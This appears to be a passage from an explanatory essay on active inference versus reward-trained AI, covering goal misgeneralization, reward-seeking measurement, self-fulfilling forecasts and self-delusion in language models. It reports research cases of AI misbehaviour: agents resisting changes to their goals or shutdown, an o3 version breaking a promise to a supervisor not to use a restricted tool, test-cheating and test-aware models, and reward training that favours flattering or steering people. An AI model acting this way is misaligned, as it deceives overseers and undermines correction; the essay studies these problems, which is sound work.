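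The doubt is stronger if C also covers the agent's own character. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, describe preferences as constraints that define "the kind of thing I am". If C gave a probability of 0.99 to the agent keeping its present character, a change of character would score 4.605 (−ln 0.01), and the agent would have a strong reason to prevent it. A designer could leave such preferences out, but the agent would still resist changes to its goals.

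### Shared models

Friston and colleagues hope that people and machines will come to share parts of their generative models. Two agents with a common model can interpret each other's messages, predict each other and take each other's perspective. Explicit models would let people inspect a machine's beliefs. The researchers' roadmap leads from curious agents to "sympathetic" ones that recognize users' dispositions, and then to networks of people and machines. In 2022, they considered the theory of sympathetic agents established but its demonstration in software provisional. They acknowledge that shared intelligence could suppress diversity or settle into something like a predator–prey relationship, and that technical measures alone cannot prevent abuses of power.

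*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent infer other agents' world models, including their preferences, and act to fulfil those preferences. It sketches a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, as rules for acting cautiously to minimize harm to others' well-being. The paper is a conceptual roadmap and leaves numerical tests for later. It cites AXIOM as evidence that parts of the approach are practical, but AXIOM learned to play games and did not have to infer what anyone wanted.

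A shared model of the world doesn't imply shared preferences. A robot and its owner can agree that the owner will press the off button with probability 0.2, while the robot's preference distribution C gives "off" only 0.05. The robot can close the gap by changing C or by changing the owner's behavior. Either change makes the two more predictable to each other, but only the first counts as correction. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) includes agents that can alter their own desires to make them more compatible with a partner's. The agents are two simple automata looking for food on a ring of cells, and neither has authority over the other. For corrigibility, the machine would have to adjust to the person, and it would have to keep accepting correction after it became confident that it understood the person.

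## Learned preferences and goal misgeneralization

The robots in the last few examples had preferences that a designer wrote down. Many agents get their goals through training instead, and goal misgeneralization happens when they learn the wrong goal. The best-known case comes from the video game CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, studied by Langosco and colleagues in 2022, that earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than seek the coin.

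A small version of this game applies to both kinds of agent. During training, a robot always finds a coin at the right-hand wall of a room. Then someone moves the coin elsewhere.

### What reward reinforces

Training an agent with reward need not make it want reward, as Alexander Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting trash away, training strengthens the computations that made it do so, and the robot may never form a concept of reward. Turner adds that a robot that cares about clean rooms has a reason not to press its own reward button, because it can foresee that doing so would make it stop cleaning.

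If reward strengthens behaviors, the next question is which ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, borrows an answer from population genetics. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let x be the share of attempts that show some behavior, and let g be its advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. Attempts with the behavior then score (1 − x)g above the average and the others score xg below it. Weighting each by how common it is gives

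rate of change of ln[x/(1 − x)] ≈ 2kgx(1 − x)

where k is a constant of the training setup. On this log-odds scale, a behavior that appears in 1% of attempts spreads about 25 times more slowly than an equally advantageous one that appears in half of them.

When the coin is always at the wall, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward. Training favors both over wandering, but which of the two prevails depends on the agent's initial tendencies and on which its network learns more easily. If the designer puts the coin elsewhere in some training levels, seeking the coin earns more reward and begins to displace running right.

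The Beam researchers fitted k to a single training run. They found that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning helps predict its behavior afterwards, but some behaviors become much more or less common during training. Also accounting for g improved the predictions.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study how a model's internal features change during training. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection part, which depends on how the trait correlates with success, and a transmission part, which covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. The researchers trained a model on grade-school math problems for 20 steps and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked 15 features that were not directly rewarded, and the equation accurately accounted for the changes in these features. A preference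 for right-hand walls could spread in the same way, through its correlation with finding coins.

On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a more general framework, "Trait Selection Decomposition", which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can remove the cause instead of training against each symptom. For the coin robot, the cause is the perfect correlation between coin and wall.

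### When a model does aim at its score

Turner's argument leaves open whether some agents learn to want reward anyway. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues try to measure this in language models. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without doing either.

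A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically when users and grader favor the same behavior. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward one coding style and that users, or the developer's leadership, prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style, so a model that always uses the style its grader rewards has a gap of 100 percentage points.

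They applied the method to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

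| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also passed a check on models with known tendencies. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 33 points, and a version trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86. But models can recognize that they are being tested, and in some transcripts they chose the user's preference because they expected graders to reward that choice.

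The trend may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in the variety of training may explain this. In a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough diversity can make it dominate even if it starts out very rare. Working out what the grader wants earns reward in every game, including those where running right does not. The toy model does not show that diversity explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

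A reward-seeking version of the coin robot would pass the test that the CoinRun agent fails. When the coin moves, the robot follows it, because reaching it still earns points. The robot goes wrong when it comes to believe that its score depends on something else, or that nobody is scoring it. Varying the coin's position during training would not correct this, since a robot that predicts its grader well earns full reward in every level.

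### Preferences written by hand

An active inference planner scores each plan against its prior preferences, C, so its goal does not have to emerge from reinforcement. A designer can write C, or the agent can learn it from expert demonstrations or from its own history.

A designer who writes C by hand may specify a feature that usually accompanies the goal instead of the goal itself. For example, the robot's position is easier to measure than the presence of a coin, so the designer might give a high probability to "at the right-hand wall". When the coin moves, the robot still goes to the wall. The robot has generalized correctly from a badly written goal, but the result looks the same as in CoinRun.

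Leaving something out of C can also have unexpected effects. In the FrozenLake experiments by Sajid and colleagues, one of two squares contains a Frisbee, which is the goal, and the other contains a hole. When the researchers specified only that falling into the hole was bad, the active inference agent avoided both squares because either might contain the hole. It moved around until time ran out and scored zero. Two reinforcement learning agents with the equivalent reward did the same.

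A designer can guide an agent by giving it a preferred square for each step of a route, as Torresan and colleagues did for some of the agents on their three-by-three grid. The agents without a route improved at first, but their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50. After that, at least 60% of them reached the goal in most episodes.

Torresan and colleagues trace part of the trouble to plans the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the agent's preference distribution, C, gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan that is certain to reach the goal on its fourth move spends three moves on squares with a low preference, so its total divergence is 3 × 4.605 + 0.083 = 13.90. If the agent has no idea where an untested plan leads, it spreads its forecast evenly over the nine squares, and the divergence is 1.906 per move, or 7.62 in total. The lower total makes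 the untested plan look better than the one that works, although the agent's other scores partly correct for this. If C instead marks the route, giving 0.92 to the correct square at each move, the successful plan's total divergence falls to 4 × 0.083 = 0.33.

However, a marked route is a means of reaching the goal, and the robot may keep following it after it stops being useful. Suppose the coin in this grid starts in the goal corner, at the end of a route along the top and then down the right-hand wall. The coin then moves to the bottom left corner, and only the preference for the fourth step moves with it. Following the old route, which misses the coin, has a divergence of 4.86. The best plan that collects the coin has a divergence of 9.38 because it leaves the route for two steps. The robot therefore walks along the wall and never gets the coin, although its final preference is correct.

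### Learning from experts

Torresan and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues on learning prior preferences from experts. If the preferences are learned, the designer does not have to write C, but the demonstrations can contain the same ambiguity as the reward.

Suppose the robot watches 20 demonstrations, all of which end at the right-hand wall with a coin. It describes each ending by two features, "at the wall" and "has the coin", and treats them as independent. If it starts with one imaginary example for each value of each feature, it gives each feature a probability of 21/22 after the demonstrations. Once the coin is moved, the robot can end at the wall or with the coin, but not both. Going to the wall and going to the coin both score 0.047 + 3.091 = 3.138.

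Now suppose the robot's model has a third feature, "sees bricks", and only the right-hand wall is made of brick. Going to the bare wall then scores 3.184 and going to the coin scores 6.229, so the robot goes to the wall. Even with the same demonstrations, the robot's goal depends on how many features its model happens to use for the wall and how many for the coin.

Showing the robot demonstrations with the coin in different places would resolve the ambiguity, just as varied training levels do for a reward-trained agent, but the designer has to realize that the coin's location needs to vary.

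### Learning from familiar outcomes

Sajid and colleagues let some of their FrozenLake agents learn preferences from their own experience. Each agent starts with the same count for every possible outcome and adds to an outcome's count each time it observes it. With three possible outcomes and starting counts of 1, an agent that falls into the hole five times raises its preference for that outcome from 1/3 to 6/8.

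Some agents learned to prefer the Frisbee. Others fell into the hole first, could not get out for the rest of the episode, and learned to prefer holes. An agent that also learned about its surroundings explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as success by active inference's standard, since the agent settles into consistent behavior. But they acknowledge that such "ulterior motives" are undesirable if the designer has a particular task in mind.

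For the coin robot, this method adds a feedback loop. After 20 visits to the wall with the coin there, the robot is indifferent between the wall and the coin, as it was after the two-feature demonstrations. If it happens to choose the bare wall once, its counts for walls and for having no coin both go up. The wall then has the lower score, 2.487 against 3.226 for the coin, so the robot chooses the wall again, and each visit strengthens the preference. If it had chosen the coin first, it would have come to prefer the coin in the same way.

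### Means mistaken for ends

How often an agent visits a state also depends on how long each stage of a task takes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a related mistake in rewards learned from people. Their example has three abstract states, retold here with the coin. The robot waits at a gate that opens on one step in 100, on average. It then spends one step on a ladder, for a reward of −1, and one step at the right-hand wall, where it collects a coin for a reward of 20, before returning to the gate. A round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or 0.186 per step.

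People like to see the robot on the ladder because it is about to get the coin. If a learned reward gives the ladder +1 instead of −1, the robot can earn 1 per step by staying there, but only 21/102 ≈ 0.206 per step by collecting coins. It therefore stays on the ladder forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between a state's own reward and the value of what follows leads to this result if the coin is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

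They also show how the confusion arises. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between short clips of behavior, on the assumption that people judge only what the clips show. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In an earlier experiment with a learned reward, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level. Marklund and colleagues suggest that shutdown could fail similarly. If people want an agent to shut down and the agent is also rewarded for steps toward shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

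Their theorems don't cover preferences learned from visit frequency, but the same example shows why such preferences are risky. An expert who plays perfectly spends 98% of the time at the gate and about 1% each on the ladder and at the coin. A robot that uses these shares as C gives waiting a probability about 100 times that of collecting the coin. The table gives the divergence from C for the robot's next step.

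| Gate | Stay put | Try to go through | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on one step in 100 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | Try |
| Always opens | 0.0198 | 4.625 | Stay |

With the original gate, matching the distribution reproduces the expert's behavior, because trying the gate leads to about the right mixture of states. An agent with ln C as its reward would stay put even with this gate. If someone repairs the gate so that it always opens, an expert would collect a coin every third step, but the matching robot stops collecting coins because it learned how long the expert waited and tries to preserve that waiting.

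Sajid and colleagues' agents learned a separate preference for each time step, which can preserve the order of events. These preferences keep the robot from waiting forever, but the robot would still follow the old timetable after the gate no longer required it.

### Whether people can inspect the goal

Torresan and colleagues write that designers can specify an active inference agent's behavior "in a transparent way" through its preferences. This is an advantage in a small grid world, where anyone who reads the hole-seeking agent's program can see that it prefers holes and correct that preference before the agent acts again.

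A reward function is equally easy to read, but it shows what the designer rewarded, not what the trained agent pursues. Inspecting the CoinRun reward would have revealed the coin but not the agent's habit of running right. An active inference planner uses C to choose its actions, so C is a better guide to what it will do. A reward maximizer that plans with a readable reward function and world model has the same advantage, because the advantage comes from planning with an explicit goal.

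The advantage shrinks if a neural network learns the states. Suppose the entry in C is 0.97 for a state the designer labelled "coin". During training, this state was active whenever the robot stood at the right-hand wall with a coin in view. The network may have learned to recognize gold, bricks or both, and the entry in C would be the same in each case. The planner will look for whatever the network recognizes. The designer can read the number but still has to find out what the state represents, which is the problem that Everitt and Hutter raised for utility functions.

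Torresan and colleagues leave preferences in deep-learning versions of active inference to future work. They note that larger systems often treat the game's reward as an observation and prefer high values of it, which avoids having to describe the desired states. This keeps C readable, but it makes the agent a reward-seeker by design and gives it an incentive to tamper with its sensors.

An explicit model may still make the goal easier to test. Højmark and colleagues had to train copies of a model on invented documents to change its beliefs about graders. If a planner stores its beliefs about the coin's position separately, an engineer could change that belief directly and see whether the robot changes direction. If it still heads for the wall, the label "coin" is wrong. If a network learned the states, the engineer would first have to find where the belief is stored.

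### A moving Frisbee

None of these experiments directly compares how active inference and reward-trained agents misgeneralize goals. The closest is a FrozenLake test in which Sajid and colleagues swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times during 500 episodes. The table gives the average score, where 100 means the agent always reached the Frisbee.

| Agent | Frisbee stays put | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
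| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |

After the first swap, the active inference agent recovered within one episode, while the reinforcement learning agents took about 40 episodes. But Sajid and colleagues had built the two possible layouts into the active inference agent's model, so it only had to infer which one applied. They acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about the layout might do as well.

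The test also measures how fast agents adapt rather than what goal they learned. All the agents kept receiving scores after each swap, so they could discover their mistake. The active inference agent's preference for a positive score also came from the designers. A direct test would train both kinds of agent from images with the coin always at the wall, using the same network to recognize states. It would then stop all learning and move the coin, so the agents would have to rely on whatever goal they had acquired. The active inference agents would also have to learn C from demonstrations or experience, because a hand-written preference for the coin would give them part of the goal they are supposed to learn.

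## Language models as predictors that act

To make an AI assistant, developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it further with reward, so either kind of training could explain what the assistant does.

### Learning from text that cannot change

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model on a vast amount of existing text to lower the surprise of the tokens that actually follow. Levine describes this as reducing a KL divergence. Suppose "the soil is" is followed by "wet" in 70% of its occurrences in the training text and by "dry" in the rest. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average surprise of 0.693 nats. A model that has learned the true shares has an average surprise of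 0.611 nats, and the difference of 0.082 nats is the KL divergence that training removed.

The remaining 0.611 is the entropy of the text. Only changing the text could lower it, and the model's predictions can't do that during pretraining. If the model wrongly predicts "dry", the next word in its input is still the one the author wrote, so the model can't use one prediction to make the next prediction easier.

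Pretraining adjusts a language model's probabilities to fit a fixed body of text, whereas an active inference agent acts to make the world fit its fixed prior preferences (C). Kenny points out that an organism's predictions depend on its history and on the requirement that its future sensations be typical of the organism, while a language model's depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language. A pretrained model therefore has no obvious counterpart to C.

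*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects text from the internet to a camera, and the model to a system that predicts what the camera will show. The paper assumes such a predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible and never makes one worse to make later ones easier. Such a predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

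### Forecasts that make themselves true

When people read a forecast and act on it, the forecast can help cause what it describes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely a startup is to succeed. Investors see the answer too. If the AI announces 10%, the startup attracts little money or effort, and its chance of success really is 10%. Announcing 90% makes the chance 90%, and announcing 80% makes it 80%, though only precariously. All three forecasts are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI should give.

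A predictor graded on outcomes has an incentive to favor some outcomes over others. Its average surprise is 0.325 nats if it announces 10% or 90%, but 0.500 if it announces 80%. An inaccurate forecast can lower the average surprise further. Under the formula Heitzig uses for the founder's reaction, announcing 97% produces a true chance of about 94% and an average surprise of 0.232. An AI that chose its forecast to minimize surprise would therefore exaggerate the probability.

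A predictor can also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without aiming for one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses training that repeatedly fits a model to the latest outcomes without rewarding it for influencing them. Under Heitzig's formula, if the AI first announces 40%, the true chance is 31%. When it then announces 31%, the true chance falls to 23%, then to 17% in the next round, and the forecast eventually settles at 10%. If the AI starts at 85%, its forecast rises to 90%. The startup's chances therefore depend on the AI's first forecast, even though the AI has no preference between success and failure.

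One remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes as an AI that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer. Heitzig objects that this assumption becomes false as soon as the founder reads the answer. He proposes reporting a range chosen by a fixed rule instead. Under mild assumptions, the range runs from the chance of success if the AI declines to answer, say 40%, to the value at which repeated forecasts would settle, here 10%. The answer still influences the founder, but the AI can't choose which answer to give.

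### Incentives that a training method can hide

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners exploit their influence over their own data. They call an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training. The incentive to influence the data is absent when the data is fixed.

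In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step, the lowest possible without influencing the numbers. Always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second lowers the average loss to about 1.25.

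Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the learner after each error, almost always led to honest predictions. The adjustment depends only on the current error, so the later benefit doesn't affect it. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict above 0.5 got easier data, scored better and were copied more often. With large populations, this method often failed the test, even though the performance measure was the same.

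In a simulated news service, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news service. Developers of language models also keep some versions and discard others. If they judge versions by results that the models have influenced, selection could favor models that exert such influence, even if no single training step rewards it.

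### Closing the loop

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are unusual active inference agents. Their outputs already act on the world, for example when people carry out a model's plans, when other software uses its text, or when that text ends up on the web. In 2023, the models mostly lacked fast feedback from these effects. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to provide it by training new models on text that earlier ones wrote, by fine-tuning models on conversations with users, or by updating them continuously during use.

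They predict that models will then become more self-aware. Someone watching dozens of security camera feeds could find their own image by waving a hand, and a model could similarly learn about itself by observing the effects of its outputs. They also predict that models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them more like agents.

Feedback through training text can make predictions come true without any such drive. Suppose each new collection of text keeps 90% of the old one and replaces the rest with a model's writing, and the model always writes the more probable word, "wet". The share of "wet" rises from 70% to 73% after one round and to about 90% after ten. The lowest possible surprise falls from 0.611 to about 0.34, though no training step was designed to lower it. If the model instead sampled words according to the probabilities it had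 learned, the share would stay at 70%.

For models to learn to change the world, training would have to connect their outputs with how predictable their later inputs become. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that letting a model's outputs affect its later inputs can create an incentive to make those inputs more predictable, but that the training method determines whether the model acts on it.

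### Language models as self-predictors

In 2026, some people discussing AI alignment online took this idea further. They argued that a language model infers which world best fits the text so far, including what kind of agent it is in that world, and produces the output that fits, all without an internal reward or utility function. In their view, the model also learns to predict itself, because training pushes it to anticipate what people expect of it.

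This account defines actions and goals as kinds of belief. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it. The consequences of actions would also fit that description, so the definition includes only a minimal set of beliefs about the agent itself through which the agent affects everything else. A goal is something the agent expects to happen and that depends on its actions. For the robot that looks after a potted plant, "I will water the soil" is an action and "the soil will be wet" is a goal. "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the robot, and "the plant will die" isn't one because the robot doesn't expect it.

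Proponents cite Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes behaved unethically in artificial scenarios even though its reasoning showed it recognized them as such. Its behavior depended on whether it took the scenario for a puzzle, in which bad behavior might be expected, or for a trap. They argue that an agent with stable preferences about outcomes wouldn't vary this way. But a reward-seeker could, if it expected different behavior to earn reward in a puzzle than in a trap, so the example fits both explanations.

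The proponents acknowledge that their definition does not cover long-term goals that an agent at first considers unlikely, such as winning an Olympic medal. They suggest that a strong bias toward believing it will win the medal could make the agent's other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to fit. They do not yet have a full mathematical theory, and they have not settled how a model should combine the predictions of its parts when those parts also predict one another.

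The definition also counts too many things as goals. In Sun and Firestone's example, a person expects to drink heavily and asks friends to prevent it. Heavy drinking would be one of that person's goals under the definition, because the person expects it and it depends on the person's own actions. A bias toward certain beliefs, however improbable, could separate what an agent wants from what it merely expects. But such a bias would serve the same function as prior preferences, so the proposal seems to need something like C after all.

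### The case for reward

The main alternative view is that reward explains more of a model's behavior once developers add reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score well. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that RLHF rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. It can therefore favor steering people over answering honestly. Hubinger and colleagues, who defend the predictive view of pretrained models, are unsure whether it still describes models after RLHF.

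The grader tests by Højmark and colleagues support the reward explanation for o3, but their result did not replicate on Olmo 3, which suggests the explanation does not apply to every model. The two explanations can also both be true. Bengio and colleagues think pretraining plausibly teaches models to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse.

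Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" whose training never depends on the effects of its answers. They would label most of its training text as claims that somebody made, so that the model would treat "I must not be shut down" as evidence about the speaker rather than as a sentence to continue. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not push toward them. The argument depends heavily on these assumptions, and the proposal states what the labelling must achieve without giving a complete method. They also note that people could still build an agent around a safe predictor.

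### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model that generates text also takes its own output as input, which can mislead even a perfect predictor. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model is trained on the actions of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. The training data include which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not the information the expert had.

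As a spectator, the model can correctly infer that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When it has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1 and treats this choice as it would treat the expert's:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model is applying a rule that was correct for the expert, and it has no incentive to deceive itself, unlike Ring and Orseau's agents with a delusion box.

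The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written "do" in the mathematics of causation. The model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, so it has probability 1/2 in either case:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

What the model finds inside the box still counts as evidence. The standard active inference planner avoids this error because it forecasts each plan separately and doesn't treat its choice of plan as evidence about the world.

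Self-delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays five slot machines, choosing the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as evidence, its confidence that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.60, then drops to 0.33 after the loss, so it ends up more confident than before it played. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the loss lowers its confidence from 0.20 to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each method. The model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, while the model that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

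In a conversation, a language model should likewise treat the user's words as evidence and its own as interventions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify a paper's author, guesses "Maxwell", and then treats its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. This error could be one cause of hallucinations, in which models present false information as fact. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small when the conversation contains plenty of relevant information.

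They also describe how to train models to avoid it. The model chooses an action, an expert says what they would have done in the same situation, and training raises the probability the model gives the expert's action. The expert must be available during training, because recorded demonstrations are not always enough.

### Training on one's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues tried a different remedy, training the model on the results of its own actions. In their game, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct positions in every game, while the correct positions of the other five vary. A small model learned from games played by experts who always knew the whole code. They never needed a second try, so the model learned to expect success after setting the last switches, however it set them.

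Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predictions about whether the lock would open and the true probabilities. The divergence fell from 1.386 to 0.177 after the model trained on its own games, with its failures marked as failures. Its accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to know the five varying positions. This is early evidence from one small model and a game designed to produce the error.

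They also describe a similar error about a model's own future moves. In a three-round game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. If the training data come from random players, two-thirds of the winners began with a heart, because most players who began with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model that imitates winners therefore begins with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds, and win, if it began with one.

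If the model retrains on its own winning games, the share of games in which it begins with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in finite, fully observed environments if the original policy gives every action some probability. Retraining also closes the loop between action and training that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But keeping only the winning games rewards success, so a predictor that becomes a better agent this way is also learning from reward.

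### Reward training as inference

Reward training and prediction have a more exact connection. When developers fine-tune a language model on reward, they often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, p₀. The new model, p, then maximizes

E[r(x)] − β KL[p‖p₀]

where x is a complete output, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. (When β converted rewards into preferences, it multiplied the reward, so a large β had the opposite effect.) Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

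p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β KL[p‖p*]

The first term is the same for every model, so maximizing the penalized reward means minimizing the divergence from p*. p* is also the posterior given by Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This interpretation belongs to the control-as-inference tradition.

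Suppose a model can give three replies to a question. The table shows the optimal probabilities for different penalties.

| Reply | Reward | Pretrained model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Polite | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Detailed | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the model gives only the highest-reward reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. They argue that the usual method works because it matches a target distribution. Their evidence is that reward training without the penalty makes text less fluent and varied. A method that minimizes a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning performs about as well.

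The target p* plays the same role as soft prior preferences, and Korbak and colleagues mention active inference as a more general framework of this type. But their objective has no information-gain term, so it resembles active inference only in the pursuit of preferred outcomes.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory. For events the agent doesn't control, such as a lottery draw, p* has the same bias as optimistic inference, so the agent can only get as close to the target as its actions allow.

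### What this implies about motives

According to the formula, perfect training raises a behavior from one output in 10,000 to one in two only if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by about 9.2β. A behavior that has zero probability in the pretrained model will still have zero probability after training. A strong penalty therefore preserves much of what the model learned by predicting text, including any human drives it imitates, while a weak one lets the reward largely determine its behavior.

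The target also includes any mistakes in the reward. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which the people judging outputs agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. If the detailed reply earned its reward of 2 by flattering the judges, the optimal model with β = 1 would still produce that reply 34% of the time.

However, p* describes only what the model outputs, and different motives can lead to the same outputs. One model might give the three replies out of habit, another might predict what a helpful assistant would say, and another might work out what its grader wants. All three could match the probabilities in the table exactly and still behave differently in a new situation. Describing the training as inference therefore doesn't show that the model has no stake in the outcome. Alexander Turner makes a parallel point about reward training, which need not make a model want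 reward.

Researchers could test whether a model is a self-predictor or a reward-seeker by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They could teach one copy of the model that assistants like it usually give polite replies while graders reward detailed ones, and teach another copy the reverse. A self-predictor should give the kind of reply it was taught is usual, and a reward-seeker should give the kind it was taught graders reward.
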